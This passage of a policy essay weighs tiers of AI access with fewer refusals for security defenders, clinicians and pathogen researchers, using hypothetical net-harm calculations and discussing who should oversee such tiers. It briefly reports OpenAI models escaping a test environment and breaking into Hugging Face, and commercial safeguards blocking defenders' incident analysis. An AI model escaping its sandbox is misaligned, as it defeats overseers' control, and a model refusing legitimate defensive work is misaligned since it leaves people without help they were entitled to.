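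For bounded harms, the gap in AI Frontiers' approach closes with time, because the company gathers evidence by counting incidents of misuse while the damage is still tolerable. It is reasonable to ask for evidence before taking access away from a small group that already has it. For unbounded harms, the first evidence might be a catastrophe, so Toh and Jain's rule is safer, though a regulator using it should still consider what people would lose if they were refused access.

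The company should bear the burden of proof on anything only it can measure, even where the harm is bounded. If it won't reveal what share of incidents its monitoring catches, it shouldn't widen the tier.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a related dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench a bad policy if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. An expiry date helps with both problems. If permission for a tier lapses after a year unless the company produces the promised data, a mistaken early decision does less damage.

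### Defensive security work

The three cases that follow use invented numbers unless the text gives a source.

Suppose a security tier leads to 1,000 additional reports of serious flaws a year, and maintainers patch 12% of them, which was the share on Anthropic's dashboard in November. Attackers would have exploited one in 200 of the patched flaws, at a cost of $10 million each time. The tier then prevents 120 × 0.005 × $10 million, or $6 million in losses. Misuse and accidents cost $3 million, leakage costs $4 million, and reduced substitution saves $0.5 million:

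Net harm = 3 + 4 − 6 − 0.5 = +$0.5 million

The tier does slightly more harm than good. It would break even if maintainers patched 13% of the flaws, and at 20% it would prevent a net $3.5 million in losses. Teams that search their own code patch far more than 20%, so a company with these figures should admit those teams first.

The chance of exploitation matters just as much. If attackers would have used only one in 400 of the flaws, maintainers would have to patch 26% for the tier to break even. Tracking each month's reports for 90 days would show the patch rate, and the waiting-list trial would measure how much safer the members' own systems become.

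The low figure for substitution fits a recent case. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, describes the investigation by Hugging Face's staff. They had to show an AI model the attackers' commands and code, but the safeguards on commercial models blocked the work. They ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead, and within hours reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, which usually takes days.

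These professionals switched, as the substitution argument predicts, but nothing in the account suggests that switching caused any damage. The refusals did delay them during an emergency. Ondrejka acknowledges that his company, which sells AI software to military commands, has an interest in looser access rules. He also concedes that intruders could steal a verified defender's login, but still thinks a tier for defenders should "earn its keep".

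### Clinicians asking about overdoses and lethal doses

Suppose verified clinicians ask 100,000 questions a year that the public model would have blocked. They could usually phone a poison centre or check a reference book instead, but in 2,000 urgent cases they have no other source in time. Suppose also that 88% of the answers are right, as GPT-4.1's were on the safe limits of recreational drugs. If one in 20 of the right answers in urgent cases prevents serious harm, the tier protects 88 patients a year.

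It also produces 12,000 wrong answers. If clinicians catch 95% of those, 600 get through, and if a tenth of the 600 injure somebody, the errors harm 60 patients. They belong under misuse, which includes accidents. Suppose deliberate misuse harms two more people and shared logins harm three, while five patients escape harm because their clinicians stopped using a worse tool:

Net harm = 62 + 3 − 88 − 5 = −28 patients

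The tier harms more people than it protects if clinicians catch fewer than about 93% of the errors. At 90%, wrong answers injure 120 patients and the net harm is 32 people.

Vetting has little effect on this result, because deliberate misuse and shared logins account for only five cases. The accuracy of the answers matters far more. If 95% of them were right, the tier would spare a net 45 patients even if clinicians caught only 90% of the errors. A company with these figures should keep identity checks light and focus on correcting the answers.

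Before opening the tier, the company can measure how many errors clinicians catch by planting mistakes in answers about simulated patients, which endangers no one. With 500 planted mistakes spread over many clinicians, an estimated catch rate near 93% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. If the result were clearly above the threshold, the company could then run a randomised trial in clinics.

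### Work on dangerous pathogens

Take a tier of 500 scientists. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, including a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that a member attempts an attack, misuse costs 50 expected deaths a year. Suppose leakage costs another 30 and the members' research saves 200 lives. Substitution is zero if no open-weight model can do this work:

Net harm = 50 + 30 − 200 − 0 = −120 deaths

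Access would do more harm than good if the chance that a user makes an attempt in a given year is above about 1 in 29,000. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is lower, the company would need roughly 88,000 user-years without an attempt, which would take 500 scientists 176 years. If a track record were the only possible evidence, the company should therefore refuse access.

However, the company can test how much the model would help an attacker. Suppose trials with trained biologists showed that the model adds only a tenth of the assumed chance of success. Expected deaths from misuse and leakage would fall from 80 to 8. Even if members and outsiders were both ten times as likely to attempt an attack, expected deaths would return to 80, still well below the 200 lives saved. Uplift trials can justify access where a clean record can't, because they show how much the model could help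 each attacker, even if nobody knows how many attackers there are.

The trials should include the best open-weight model, and the company should set a threshold beforehand, as Anthropic did for its virus protocols in April. Under the procedure described here, if a new model crossed the threshold, the company would close those requests until it had added other controls, such as having its own staff run the model.

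Real trials are small, and no trial is likely to establish "a tenth" with much precision. A company should therefore require the benefit to exceed the estimated harm by a wide margin. In this example a margin of 2.5 to 1 is too small, because the harm would exceed the benefit if the true chance of an attempt were three or four times the estimate.

### Who should judge

The company holds most of the data needed for these decisions. It also sells the access and chooses the members, which gives it reasons to count benefits generously and to admit good customers. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) identifies a similar conflict: developers who control access could favour research that suits their priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. A company running a security tier could abuse its position in the same way by rejecting a rival's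 staff or a researcher who had embarrassed it. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic does this, but the figures on rejections that might reveal it aren't public.

Independent evaluators could check the company's numbers, but they often get too little information and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers usually see only a model's answers, learn little about how the company built it, and have days rather than weeks to test it. Two organisations had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues want companies to give evaluators deeper access to riskier models, but acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could misuse a version without refusals. To judge a tier, evaluators would also need members' logs, rejected applications and reports of abuse,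 which model testing doesn't require.

Evaluators have conflicts of interest too. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many are small and can come to depend financially on the companies they assess. Companies could pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the evaluator.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor hired by the company can report that a tier is failing but can't close it.

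A regulator could decide whether to open, widen, narrow or close a tier, and could also demand the logs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Toh and Jain consider thresholds written into law slow and coarse, and would prefer to have an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, certify the tiers. Speed matters because tiers can change quickly. OpenAI changed which models its Blue tier covered within four months.

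Governments can go further and approve individual customers, as the United States did in June. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported in July that a programme called Gold Eagle would let a central body decide which partners get new models. A government may know from criminal or intelligence records that an applicant with perfect credentials is dangerous, which an AI company could not discover by itself.

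The main objection is favouritism. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration decided in August not to publish its framework for reviewing new models, including the thresholds and the list of "trusted partners" who get them early. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the hypothetical example of officials secretly trusting the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, with a new model before an election. The complaint doesn't come only from the president's opponents. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who objects to a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

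The framework concerns early access rather than reduced refusals, but secret criteria would be just as bad for a tier with fewer refusals. A rejected applicant who doesn't know the reason can't correct a mistake, and nobody else can tell a security judgement from a political one. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the president. Disclosure and court review would also suit decisions about individual applicants.

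It makes sense to divide these decisions among the company, an outside body and the government. The company can admit and remove members day to day, because it sees the requests and can act within minutes. For bounded harms, an outside body with access to the logs could check each year whether the results have crossed the published thresholds. For pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure, the same body should have to approve a tier before it opens. The government could be limited to objecting to named applicants, with reasons that a court can examine.

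Some defenders will be left out no matter who judges. The June clearance of Mythos 5 covered American companies and agencies, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether the unpublished framework allows developers to share models with foreign governments. A hospital in Malawi can run the same software as one in Ohio and attract the same criminals, but it is less likely to have accredited testers, a security certificate or staff to fill in the application. It benefits when tier members get a flaw in that software patched, but it gets no help investigating a break-in or securing its own network.

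The net harm formula includes losses among excluded organizations, so an evaluator who looks only at members and their clients will underestimate the harm of exclusion. Lowering the entry standard for everybody would let in attackers as well as hospitals. A better option is for a country's incident response team to pass the vetting once and use the model on behalf of hospitals, water companies and small firms that couldn't pass it themselves.
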